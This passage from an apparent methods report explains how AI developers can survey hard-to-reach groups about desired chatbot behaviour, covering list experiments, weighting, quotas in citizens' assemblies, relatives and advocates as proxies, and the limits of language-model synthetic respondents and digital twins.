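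Surveys in small languages without a written form may need recordings from the start. Speech software could make the recordings cheaper, but native speakers should check every one, since a language model trained on few examples of a language can make mistakes that no one at the company would notice.

### People who are afraid to answer honestly

People living under a repressive government may give false answers even to survey questions they understand. The list experiment reduces this risk because respondents don't have to say whether they agree with a sensitive statement.

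Suppose researchers divide 1,000 people at random into two groups of 500. The first group sees three harmless statements:

- A chatbot should be able to tell jokes.
- A chatbot should help children with their homework.
- A chatbot should keep every answer to one sentence.

The second group sees the same three and a fourth: "A chatbot should answer questions about events that the government censors." Respondents say only *how many* of the statements they agree with. Because the groups are random, they should agree with the three harmless statements equally often on average, so any difference comes from the fourth:

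share who agree = average for the long list − average for the short list

If the averages are 1.9 and 1.6, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement. Someone who answers "two" has revealed nothing about it.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If the counts vary by about one statement from person to person, the margin of error is around 12 points. Asking the same 1,000 people directly would give a margin of about 3 points, but that is little use if many of them lie. The protection also fails for people who agree with all four statements, because answering "four" reveals their opinion. Researchers therefore include at least one harmless statement that few people will support, like the one about one-sentence answers.

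Political scientists have used the method to check polls in Russia and China. In early 2015, Timothy Frye and colleagues estimated that about 80% of Russians supported Vladimir Putin, within 10 points of the result from direct questions. When they repeated the work between 2020 and 2022, the list estimates were 10 to 20 points below the polls. But placebo lists, whose extra statement was not sensitive, also gave figures that were too low. People seem to undercount when a list gets longer, so fear may not explain the whole gap.

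In China, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found a larger gap. More than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with 50% to 70% in list experiments. They consider the 50% to 70% range an upper limit on true support, since some people may have been too afraid to answer honestly even in a list experiment.

Researchers can't learn from a list experiment why people hold an opinion or which respondents hold it, though a big enough sample allows rough comparisons between groups. The method also doesn't help with people who refuse the survey, and it can't make a dangerous survey safe. If the authorities might punish someone for merely seeing the fourth statement, a developer should not run the survey there.

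Simpler precautions may be enough for people with insecure legal status in freer countries. Interviewers don't need to ask about status if they recruit through a migrants' organisation. They can describe an imaginary woman without papers who asks a chatbot whether a hospital will report her, and ask what the chatbot should say. Participants can draw on their own experience without admitting to anything.

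### Which methods suit open questions

To learn people's values, AI developers need open questions to find out which principles people care about, and percentages to find out how many people support them. Few of these methods are good at both.

| Method | Open questions | Percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Time-location sampling | Good, if there is somewhere quiet to talk | Good for people who visit the listed places |
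| Respondent-driven sampling | Good, though friends may repeat each other's ideas | Rough, with a wide margin of error |
| Sampling through institutions | Good, if staff stay out of the room | Good, if researchers get the full list |
| Picture cards | Limited, unless people can add ideas of their own | Usable when answers are consistent |
| Voice questionnaire | Possible with recorded answers, which someone must translate | Good |
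| List experiment | Unsuitable | One sensitive statement at a time, with a wide margin of error |

The longer each interview takes, the fewer people a team of interviewers can survey. In 2022, the King County team added a 90-minute open interview to its survey, which greatly reduced the number of people it could reach. The California team separated the two tasks, collecting 3,198 questionnaires and conducting 365 in-depth interviews. It chose people for the interviews partly because they seemed able to discuss the subject at length. Interviewing people chosen this way can uncover ideas and reasons, but it can't show how common they are.

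Recruiting through acquaintances also makes it harder to hear every idea. A developer who interviews 20 randomly chosen members of a group has an 88% chance of hearing an idea that a tenth of the group would raise. If the 20 come from a few circles of friends and provide only as much information as 10 random people, the chance falls to about 65%. The developer can raise it by starting with many different people and interviewing only one or two from each chain of referrals.

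## Can weighting or quotas make up for people who did not answer?

Every survey misses some people, even with the right method for each hard-to-survey group. Researchers usually correct for this by weighting the answers so that the sample matches known population figures. Quotas serve a similar purpose earlier, by controlling who enters the sample. Both can remove a lot of error, but only if the people who answer are similar to the missing people they stand in for.

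### How weighting works

The simplest method is post-stratification. Researchers divide the population into cells, such as age groups, look up the size of each cell in a census, and calculate:

weight = cell's share of the population ÷ cell's share of the sample

Suppose people over 65 are 20% of a country's adults but only 5% of an online sample. Each older respondent gets a weight of 4, and each younger one a weight of about 0.84. If 50% of the younger respondents and 40% of the older ones agree with a statement, overall agreement is 49.5% before weighting and 48% after.

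Using several traits at once quickly creates too many cells. Six age groups, two sexes, four levels of education and 50 states make 2,400 combinations, so a survey of 1,000 people would leave most of them empty.

Raking avoids this by matching one trait at a time. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) describes it as the standard method at the Pew Research Center and many other pollsters. Suppose half of a population are women and 40% of the population has a degree. A sample of 100 contains 30 men and 30 women with a degree, and 10 men and 30 women without one.

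1. Researchers weight the men up from 40% to 50% of the sample and the women down from 60% to 50%.
2. Graduates now make up 62.5%, so researchers weight them down to 40% and everyone else up to 60%.
3. This reduces the men's share to 44%, so researchers adjust for sex again.
4. They repeat these steps until both traits match.

Raking requires only the total for each trait, not for every combination of traits, so a raked sample can have the right shares of women and of graduates but the wrong share of female graduates.

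Multilevel regression with post-stratification deals with small cells differently. Researchers fit a statistical model that predicts people's answers from traits such as age, education and region. They use it to estimate agreement in every cell, multiply each estimate by the cell's share of the population, and add up the results. In cells with few respondents, the estimate moves towards the answers of similar people elsewhere, roughly like this:

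cell estimate = (n × average in the cell + k × average among similar people) ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of respondents in the cell, and k is larger when similar cells differ little from each other. If k is 16 and all four respondents in a cell agree, compared with 40% of similar people, the estimate is 52%. If the cell had 400 respondents and all of them agreed, the estimate would be about 98%.

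A statistics blog post, *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis is not what you do...* (2018), argues that such methods help mainly by letting researchers adjust for more variables. But each question needs its own model, so a developer with hundreds of statements would need hundreds of models, although software can automate most of the work.

### When respondents differ from the people they stand in for

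All three methods rely on the same assumption: within each cell, people who answered resemble people who did not.

Suppose a fifth of people over 65 are offline, and 40% of those online agree with a statement but only 15% of those offline do. The true figure for the age group is 35% (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15%). An online survey finds 40%, and weighting by age doesn't change that, because it only gives the same respondents more influence. In the example above, the true national figure would then be 47%, and weighting would reduce the error from 2.5 points to 1 point but could not remove the rest.

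Weighting can also increase the error. Suppose half of older people are offline, and 60% of the older people online agree but only 20% of those offline do. The true national figure is now 48%. The survey shows 50.5% before weighting and 52% after, because weighting gives more influence to older people online, who are unusually likely to agree. In a presentation, Mercer (2017) cited a test of 17 online samples, 12 of which had larger errors after weighting.

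Leaving the data unweighted also involves an assumption. Rodemann and colleagues argue that making no assumptions about the population in effect means making the strongest one, that the sample is good enough as it is.

The developer in the example might try weighting on internet use as well as age. But an online survey has no offline respondents, so the weight would be 20% divided by zero. Researchers usually merge an empty cell with a neighbouring one, so women who use the internet would stand in for Joan again. Multilevel regression can produce an estimate for an empty cell, but that estimate comes entirely from people in other cells.

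A nearly empty cell causes problems too. If offline people are 10% of the population but only 10 of 1,000 respondents, each gets a weight of 10. A single offline person who changes their mind then moves the national result by a full point. Statisticians estimate the loss of precision with this formula, in which the weights average 1:

effective sample size = respondents ÷ (1 + variance of the weights)

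Here the 1,000 respondents are only about as informative as 550 with equal weights.

### Why a very large sample can still be wrong

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived an exact formula for the error of a sample average, whether or not the sample is random:

error = ρ × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ

N is the size of the population, and n is the number of respondents. σ is the spread of opinion, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between answering the survey and holding the opinion. In a random sample with no refusals, ρ is close to zero because chance decides who takes part.

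If 50,000 volunteers from a country of 250 million adults answer a survey and ρ is 0.001, the error is about 3.5 percentage points, although the usual margin of error would be only ±0.4 points. A random sample of 200 people would be about as accurate.

A correlation of 0.001 can matter, because correlations are always small when few people answer. In the earlier example about trust in chatbots, where the two groups' chances of answering were 12% and 8%, the error was 10 points and the correlation was about 0.07. If the chances were 0.12% and 0.08%, the correlation would be only about 0.006, but the error would still be 10 points.

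Researchers can't calculate ρ without knowing the true figure, and for most opinions nobody does. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted first doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, a study published in *Nature*, compared that count with three online surveys:

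| Survey | Responses | Whom it invited | Main weighting variables | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | Age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 a wave | Households with an email address or mobile number on file | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 a wave | Members of a panel recruited from random addresses | Age, gender, race, education, region, income, party | 4.2 points |

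Both large surveys overstated vaccination. In April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The smallest survey's 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

The choice of weighting variables explains part of the difference. After weighting, people with at most a high school education made up 21% of the Facebook sample, compared with 39% of adults, and this group was less likely to be vaccinated. But the Census Bureau weighted its survey by education and race, and the result was still off by 14 points.

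Recruitment seems to have mattered more. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey using only the Facebook survey's age and gender variables, its vaccination estimate was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points too high. Ipsos had also given tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home. Only 21 of them answered that wave, but leaving out those 21 would have raised the Axios-Ipsos estimate by half a point.

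Other countries had similar problems. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was off by 37 points on average, compared with 14 points for one with 2,700. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* examined 34 German surveys and found a median error of 9.8 points, with estimates usually too high. Small surveys aren't always more accurate, though. Bradley and colleagues also examined three other small or medium-sized American surveys, and two missed the official figure.

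*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to their work, objects that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose. For example, a survey that gets the level wrong might still be useful for following a trend. This is true if the bias stays constant, but here it grew, so the two large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. They were also poor at ranking states in March 2021, but much better by May.

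The same problem could easily affect surveys about AI. Anthropic reported a margin of error of ±0.6 points for its survey of nearly 52,000 Americans. A correlation of 0.001 between taking part and holding an opinion would cause an error about six times that margin. Weighting probably removes some of this error, but nobody can check how much, because there is no official count of what people want from a chatbot. A developer that repeats such a survey every year could also mistake a change in who volunteers for a change in opinion.

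### How much bias weighting removes

Researchers can test weighting by including questions whose true answers they know from official statistics or high-quality government surveys. Mercer and colleagues did this in 2016 with 24 such questions and more than 30,000 interviews from three opt-in panels. Before weighting, the estimates were wrong by 8.4 percentage points on average. Weighting by age, sex, education, race and region reduced this to 7.6 points. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity reduced it to 6 points at best, so about 70% of the bias remained.

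The choice of variables mattered much more than the choice of method. Mercer and colleagues compared raking with two alternatives:

- In matching, researchers take a model sample that resembles the population, find the most similar volunteer for each person in it, and discard the other volunteers.
- In propensity weighting, they estimate how likely each kind of person is to be in the volunteer sample, then give more weight to the less likely kinds.

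Neither method, nor any combination of methods, beat raking by more than 0.3 points. With raking, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people reduced the margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average bias stayed at 6.3 points.

The benefit of weighting depended on the subject. On political engagement, the average error was 22.3 points before weighting, and weighting that included political variables cut it to 10.6. On personal finances, the same variables made the results slightly worse. One of the largest errors in the unweighted data was on tablet ownership, at 20 points. An opt-in survey about AI may therefore have a larger bias than the average suggests, and ordinary demographic weights may do little to correct it.

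Pew repeated the exercise in 2021 with about 30,000 adults, this time including three panels recruited from random addresses. Mercer and Lau (2023), in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, applied the same weights to all six samples:

| Group | Average error, opt-in samples | Average error, random-address panels |
|---|---|---|
| All adults, 28 benchmarks | 5.8 points | 2.6 points |
| Aged 18 to 29, 25 benchmarks | 11.2 points | 3.6 points |
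| Hispanic adults, 25 benchmarks | 10.8 points | 3.6 points |

Much of the error in the opt-in samples seems to have come from people who did not answer truthfully. On average, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the random-address panels. The share was 15% among those who gave their age as 18 to 29 and 19% among those who said they were Hispanic. If a developer weights up young or Hispanic respondents because it has too few of them, it also gives more influence to these careless or dishonest answers.

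Fraudulent answers can change a survey's main result. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) describes a YouGov survey that appeared to show a rise in churchgoing among young adults. YouGov later found that it had not applied its fraud checks properly, and that fraudulent respondents in some demographic groups had shifted the main result by a few points.

Panels recruited at random also have weaknesses. All three of Pew's overestimated voter turnout by 8 or 9 points, even though the weights included voter registration and volunteering, while two of the opt-in samples came within 1 point. Verasight, a survey company, cites an analysis finding that Trump supporters were less likely to answer the 2020 American National Election Study, although the study's response rate was 36.7%.

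Newer comparisons disagree about how well weighting works. Rohr, Silber and Felderer found in *Comparing the Accuracy of Univariate, Bivariate, and Multivariate Estimates* that opt-in surveys were clearly less accurate for simple percentages and that adjustment improved them somewhat. The differences were smaller for relationships between variables. Langer, a pollster, lists eight studies in which adjustment did not consistently improve accuracy.

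The most encouraging result comes from *A Demonstration of Propensity-Score Weighting to Adjust a Social Media Nonprobability Sample* (Pollard, Robbins and Griswold, 2026), which compared Twitter users with a probability sample that took the same survey. The Twitter users were younger, better educated and more liberal. After weighting by demographics, political ideology, personality and technology use, the two samples matched on 25 of 27 political attitudes. However, ideology predicts political attitudes unusually well, and nobody knows of an equally good predictor of opinions about how a chatbot should behave. The comparison could also have missed moderate differences because the Twitter sample had only 822 people.

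In Slovenia, an opt-in panel did almost as well as a probability panel. Vehovar and Čehovin (2026), in *Evaluating probability and nonprobability online panels*, compared both with official and academic surveys on about 1,000 items, measuring each error as a percentage of the benchmark. The median error was 14% for the probability panel and 16% for the opt-in panel. When they applied the same measure to Pew's American data, it was 12% for probability panels and 29% for opt-in panels. The quality of opt-in panels varies a good deal between countries, so a developer can't assume that an American result holds elsewhere.

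Their results by subject are worrying for AI surveys. The probability panel had statistically significant errors of more than 10% in 69% of its estimates about information technology, compared with 8% of those about tourism. The panel was online-only, in a country where 12% of people did not use the internet, and its members were more skilled with technology than the public.

### Quotas in citizens' assemblies

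Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually can't rely on weighting, because every member has one seat and one vote. They use quotas instead. They send thousands of invitations to randomly chosen people, and an algorithm draws the panel at random from those who accept, subject to the quotas. For example, a panel of 40 might have to include between 19 and 21 women.

Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) report in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* that only 2% to 5% of people typically accept an invitation to join a citizens' panel. They propose selecting each volunteer with a probability inversely proportional to that person's chance of volunteering. If 5% of graduates accept but only 1% of other people do, a volunteer without a degree should be five times as likely to get a seat as a volunteer with one. Organisers don't know these chances, but they can estimate them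 by comparing the volunteers with a survey of the public. The method requires everyone to have some chance of volunteering. If nobody from a group would ever accept, organisers still have no one from that group to select.

Quotas conflict with the idea that every volunteer should have an equal chance of selection. Suppose 80 graduates and 20 people without a degree volunteer for 20 seats, and the quotas reserve half the seats for people without a degree. Each graduate then has a 12.5% chance, while everyone else has a 50% chance.

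*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm, LEXIMIN, that makes volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. It finds panels that meet the quotas and sets up a lottery between them that raises the lowest chance of any volunteer as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In one assembly, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so an equal chance would have been 6.4%. An older algorithm gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, while the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was 2.6%.

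This makes the draw fairer to volunteers, but it does nothing for the 95% or more who did not accept the invitation. Quotas on single traits can also miss combinations, so a panel with enough women and enough young people may still have few young women. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes how volunteers who can guess which traits are scarce may lie about themselves to get a seat. Some members also drop out after selection. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) found that dropout rates differed between groups in 25 assemblies, so a panel that met its quotas when it was selected may not meet them when it convenes.

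### Quotas for opinions

Organisers often hope that a panel with the right mix of ages, sexes and regions will also have the right mix of opinions. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested this using people's level of concern about the climate. They treated 1,151 British survey respondents as a small population and drew 250 panels of 40 people from it under each of several sets of rules. They measured what share of a panel's seats would have to go to people with a different level of concern for the panel to match the population.

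| Selection | Average mismatch on climate concern | Seats out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw without quotas | 9.4% | 3.8 |
| Quotas on seven demographic traits | 9.5% | 3.8 |
| Quotas on demographics and party | 9.1% | 3.6 |
| Quotas on demographics, party and climate concern | 3.5% | 1.4 |

Demographic quotas did not help, and adding a quota on party made almost no difference, even though party and climate concern were moderately related. Only a quota on climate concern itself clearly improved the match.

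These random panels came straight from the group they had to match, so the 9.4% comes only from chance in drawing 40 people. In a real assembly, the pool is already skewed because so few people accept the invitation, and demographic quotas may correct part of that skew. The study therefore shows that organisers can't count on such quotas to balance an opinion they have not measured, but it doesn't show that the quotas are useless.

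Kalayci and colleagues also asked people which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better. Sharing a party or a level of climate concern mattered more than sharing any demographic trait. Yet *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) reports that assemblies have rarely selected members by political views. It describes a British panel that did, and that also selected by climate concern.

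An assembly on AI could do the same with trust in AI or experience of using it. The organisers would need to know how common each level of trust or experience is among the public, and they can't learn that from their own volunteers.

### Reducing the remaining bias

The most useful weighting variables are related both to whether people answer and to what they think. For a survey about AI, these probably include how often people go online, whether they use AI, and how much they trust technology companies. In DSIT's survey of random British addresses, 59% of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months. Suppose 85% of a developer's online sample had done so, and 60% of users and 30% of non-users agree with a principle. Weighting the sample to DSIT's figure would lower agreement from about 56% to 48%, so the principle would no longer have a majority. This still assumes that non-users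 who take online surveys think like non-users who don't.

Researchers can check that assumption with a small, high-quality reference sample. *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025) explains that the bias in a volunteer sample can't be corrected from that sample alone. A developer with 20,000 volunteers could put its most important questions to 1,000 people at randomly chosen addresses, with the option to answer on paper or by telephone. It could then weight the volunteers to resemble the reference sample and see which questions still have different results. For those questions, it should generally use the smaller sample for percentages and the volunteers for ideas and reasons.

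Asking the same questions in both surveys also helps with careless answers. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) proposes a way to correct for careless answers and self-selection together. It also warns that simply deleting suspicious respondents may make matters worse. For example, if most of the people deleted claimed to be young, the few young people left would need very large weights.

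Some people in the reference sample will not respond either, so part of the budget should go to following them up, for instance by visiting a random selection. Vehovar and Čehovin's benchmark surveys used such follow-ups and had response rates above 50%. Online panels were cheaper, but spending the savings on more online interviews usually could not make up for the lost accuracy, because most of the error was bias. The exceptions were mainly small samples and small subgroups, where chance matters more.

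A developer that can't afford any of this can still publish worst-case bounds next to the weighted result. In the example where a fifth of people over 65 are offline, the bounds are 32% and 52%, a range that includes the true figure of 35%. A weighted result of 40% from 10,000 older volunteers would have a margin of error of about 1 point, which would wrongly exclude 35%.

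## Can relatives, advocates or language models answer for people who were not asked?

A developer could ask someone who knows the people it missed, or have a language model predict their answers, instead of reweighting the answers it collected. Parents often don't know what their children think about AI, but a relative who has known an adult for decades might do better. The best evidence on how well relatives do comes from medicine, where they regularly have to decide for patients who can't.

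### How well relatives predict a patient's choices

When a patient can't make decisions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, who is a close relative or someone the patient chose in advance. The surrogate is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made. To test how well surrogates do this, researchers ask people who can still decide for themselves which treatments they would want in a situation such as a long coma. They then ask each person's surrogate to predict the answers.

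*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and found that the surrogates were right 68% of the time. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, they were right 79% of the time about the patient's current health but only 58% of the time about scenarios involving dementia. Questions about AI probably resemble the dementia scenarios more, because a daughter has little experience to go on when she predicts how her father would want a chatbot to behave if he has never used one.

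Surrogates' high accuracy can be misleading if most patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 195 of 200 patients said they would want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. The surrogates were right in 96% of cases, but someone who knew nothing about the patients and always answered "yes" would have been right in 97.5%. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug.

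Researchers use a statistic called kappa to correct for this:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance alone would produce about 95% agreement here, so kappa is only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In another of the study's scenarios, about joining a clinical trial, kappa was slightly below zero. A developer that wants to know how a missing group differs from everyone else should look at kappa as well as percentage agreement.

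### Why surrogates get it wrong

Surrogates often assume that the patient wants what they would want. *Research Advance Directives*, an article on dementia research, cites a study by Marks and Arkes in which 62.5% of surrogates made judgments that reflected their own wishes for the patient rather than the patient's preferences. The wording of the question also matters. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* describes evidence that people expect others to take about the same risks as they would, but choose more cautiously when deciding for someone else. A developer who asks a son to answer for his mother should therefore ask him to predict her answer rather than decide what a chatbot should do for her.

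Projection can help because relatives often think alike. But suppose 70% of patients and 70% of surrogates would want a treatment, but each surrogate's preference is unrelated to the patient's. Surrogates who project their own preferences would be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while always predicting the majority's choice would be right 70% of the time.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested a crude rule based on what the general public wants. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates who knew the patients were right in 78.4% of the same cases, which were probably easier than average. However, such a rule would be useless for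 a survey, because it gives everyone in the same situation the same answer.

Attempts to make surrogates more accurate have had mixed results. In the 2006 review, surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't help either. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two small studies with better results. In one, surrogates were more accurate after listening to the patient discuss values with a member of the research team. A developer could try this, but people who are able to discuss the questions can usually answer them themselves.

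### What happens to the percentages

A developer may care less about each person's answer than about the overall percentage. Unfortunately, surrogates' errors don't necessarily cancel out when the developer adds up their answers. If surrogates are right 68% of the time whether the true answer is yes or no, then:

reported share = true share × 0.68 + (1 − true share) × 0.32

If 90% of care-home residents want a chatbot to say that it is a machine, 64% of the relatives answering for them will say that they do. If only 10% want it, 36% of the relatives will say so. Random errors pull every result towards 50%, so a principle that nearly everyone supports looks controversial. The developer could correct for this if it knew how often relatives were wrong on that question, but it would first have to ask some residents.

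Relatives are more useful for recalling what a person said or did than for predicting their answers. A daughter may be unable to predict whether her mother wants an AI system to report a missed pill, but she may remember that her mother was furious when a neighbour reported one. Interviewers can ask about such incidents and record them separately from the relative's own opinion.

### Advocates as informants

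Advocacy groups know less about any one person than relatives do, but they have seen many more cases. A prisoners' rights organisation may know that people can't look up a web address from a cell, and a homelessness charity may know that its clients lose their phones every few months. A developer would need a lot of interviews to learn these things from scratch.

Advocates may not know how common an opinion is in the group they speak for. They hear mostly from people who ask for help, and their own backgrounds may differ from those of most of the group. In *Affirmative Advocacy* (2007), the political scientist Dara Strolovitch surveyed 286 American organisations that speak for women, racial minorities and people with low incomes. The organisations were much less active on issues affecting disadvantaged members of these groups than on issues affecting better-off ones. An AI developer that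 consulted only such organisations might hear more about software that screens professional job applicants than about software that decides who gets welfare.

People who work with a group can also disagree with its members about even what to call them. In 2016, Lorcan Kenny and colleagues published a survey of 3,470 people in the UK's autism community. Many autistic adults endorsed "autistic", but far fewer professionals did. Almost half of the professionals endorsed "person with autism", which was less popular among autistic adults. A developer that asked only professionals which term its chatbot should use could easily pick the one autistic adults like less. Advocacy groups are different from professionals, and autistic people run some of them, so it matters who leads an organisation and how it consults its members.

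A developer can use advocates' knowledge without relying on their estimates of a group's opinions. It can ask them to list problems, suggest principles for a vote and correct misleading questions. It can also ask several organisations to predict the results before it surveys a small random sample of the group. If their predictions for a question are 40 percentage points apart, at least one is badly wrong, and the developer will know to ask about that opinion most carefully.

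### How a language model answers as someone else

A language model can produce thousands of survey answers in minutes, much faster than researchers can interview relatives or advocates. Researchers call the people a model simulates synthetic respondents. To simulate Joan, a researcher would write a prompt describing a 70-year-old American woman who lives alone and doesn't use the internet, add a survey question with its answer options, and tell the model to answer as she would. The researcher then repeats this for a whole population of profiles and adds up the answers.

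A richer version, often called a digital twin, includes a real person's earlier survey answers or the transcript of an interview with them. Researchers then compare the twin's answers with that person's actual ones in several ways:

- Individual accuracy is how often the model gives the same answer as the person.
- Correlation shows whether the people it rates as most favourable really are the most favourable.
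- The error in the overall distribution is half the sum of the differences between the model's share and the real share for each option.
- Group comparisons show whether it reproduces real gaps, for example between religious groups.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a model that always gives the majority's answer can have high individual accuracy but can't identify who disagrees.

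In a promising early test in 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 short descriptions of real participants in a US election survey. Its predictions of how they had voted matched their own reports in more than 80% of cases, though it was much less accurate for independents. Votes are unusually easy to predict because party loyalty is such a strong guide to them. That year, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models with Pew's opinion surveys and found that the models reflected the views of some groups poorly, including people over 65 and widowed people. Describing the group in the prompt didn't solve the problem.

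In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT rate social and political groups while imitating different people. The average ratings were close to those in a real survey, but individual ratings varied less than real people's did. The results also changed when the researchers slightly reworded the prompt or repeated the same prompt a few months later.

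### Digital twins

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans to create a digital twin of each person. The twins matched their person's answers to a standard social survey about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated about 81% of their own answers, so by this standard the twins were 85% as accurate as the people themselves (0.69 ÷ 0.81).

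Later tests on a wider range of questions were less encouraging. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 studies in which twins' answers were about 75% accurate but correlated with the real ones at only about 0.2. Twins built from a person's many earlier answers were no more accurate than ones built from demographics alone. Twins also worked better for people who were educated, well-off and politically moderate. Online panels already include plenty of educated people, so the predictions would be best for people a developer could easily have surveyed.

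### Differences between groups

A developer that simulates a missing group needs to know how the group differs from everyone else. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, tested 14 language models on this, mostly small ones that anyone can download, using two surveys of Americans about inequality and national identity. For each person, they gave the model eight of that person's earlier answers and usually a demographic profile. They compared the language models with an ordinary statistical model that had the same information but was also trained on other people's answers to each question.

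The table shows how many real differences between groups the models reproduced in the survey on inequality. "Circumstances" are things like debts and savings.

| Differences between groups | Typical language model | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 82% |
| In circumstances | 76% | 92% |
| In attitudes | 22% | 77% |
| In attitudes, 20 points or more | 34% | 94% |

The language models did worst on attitudes, which are what value elicitation tries to measure. For example, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government is not responsible for providing an adequate income in retirement, but 7 of the 11 downloadable models showed atheists as more likely to say this. Better models help but don't yet solve the problem, since the best in the study reproduced about 60% of all differences.

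Wang and colleagues also gave the models one person's answers with another person's profile. The models reproduced 36% of the real differences when the results were grouped by the profile in the prompt, but only 12% when they were grouped by the actual characteristics of the people who gave the answers. This suggests the models relied much more on the demographic profile than on what the person had said. If a prompt mentions that Joan is offline, the model might produce a stereotype of an offline pensioner, even if her other answers show that she is very different.

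*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports the opposite error, with models making gaps between groups two to four times too large. The disagreement may come partly from how researchers collect the answers. Suppose a model gives members of one group a 55% chance of agreeing and members of another 45%. The gap is 10 points if researchers average these probabilities, but 100 points if they record only the likelier answer for each person. Models may therefore flatten or exaggerate the same difference depending on the method, and neither result is safe to use for a group nobody has interviewed.

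People missing from surveys often belong to several unusual groups at once, which makes them harder to simulate. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) tested eight models on 15 Pew surveys. When a model was given two characteristics, one characteristic alone explained its answers better than the combination did in 75% to 82% of groups. Adding a third made almost no difference, but real people's opinions became more distinctive as characteristics combined. If this applies to Joan, a model might answer as a typical old person or a typical person who lives alone, rather than as someone who is both.

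Polling organisations have reached similar conclusions, though they have a commercial or professional interest in interviewing people. Smith (2026), of the Pew Research Center, reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. An earlier test by Verasight, quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), had an average error of about 8 points for major demographic groups and 30 points for one small group. Verasight's newer article, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found that twins came close on questions pollsters ask often but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer ones. The result for newer questions is relevant here because most questions about how an AI system should behave are new.

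### Groups that few people write about

A language model learns about a group from text that may have been written mostly by outsiders. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson tested how this affects models' answers in a 2025 study with four models and 3,200 people, covering 16 demographic identities. For several identities, the models' answers were closer to what outsiders imagined the group would say than to what its members said. The models' answers also varied too little, which hid disagreement within the group.

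Both problems are probably worse for prisoners, who can rarely publish anything online, and for children too young to write much. The evaluations above can't confirm this, because they rely on surveys of adults living in ordinary homes and don't examine people without internet access separately. Wang, Shan and Ku also left out many comparisons involving small groups, because the surveys included too few people from those groups.

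A developer could test a language model on questions that the missing groups have already answered. It could prompt the model to answer as American prisoners and check whether its answers about who does best after early release differ from the public's, as real prisoners' answers did. It could also prompt the model to answer as digitally disengaged people in the UK and check whether the answers show the same low expectations of personal benefit from AI. A model that fails such tests isn't fit to simulate the group. But passing wouldn't prove much about its answers to new questions, because its training data may include the published results but can't include answers to questions nobody has asked.

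### Can a small sample of real people fix the model's errors?

Testing a stand-in on a new question requires answers from the people it stands in for, who are missing. Supporters of synthetic surveys have a reasonable reply, which is that a developer needs only a few of these answers to correct many predictions. The basic method, prediction-powered inference, uses this formula:

corrected result = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) for people interviewed

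Suppose a model predicts that 60% of offline people would agree with a principle. The developer interviews 200 randomly chosen offline people, for whom the model also predicted 60%, and finds that 35% agree. The developer then subtracts the 25-point error from the model's overall prediction, which gives a final estimate of 35%. This estimate is correct on average however bad the model is, because the interviews remove the model's bias.

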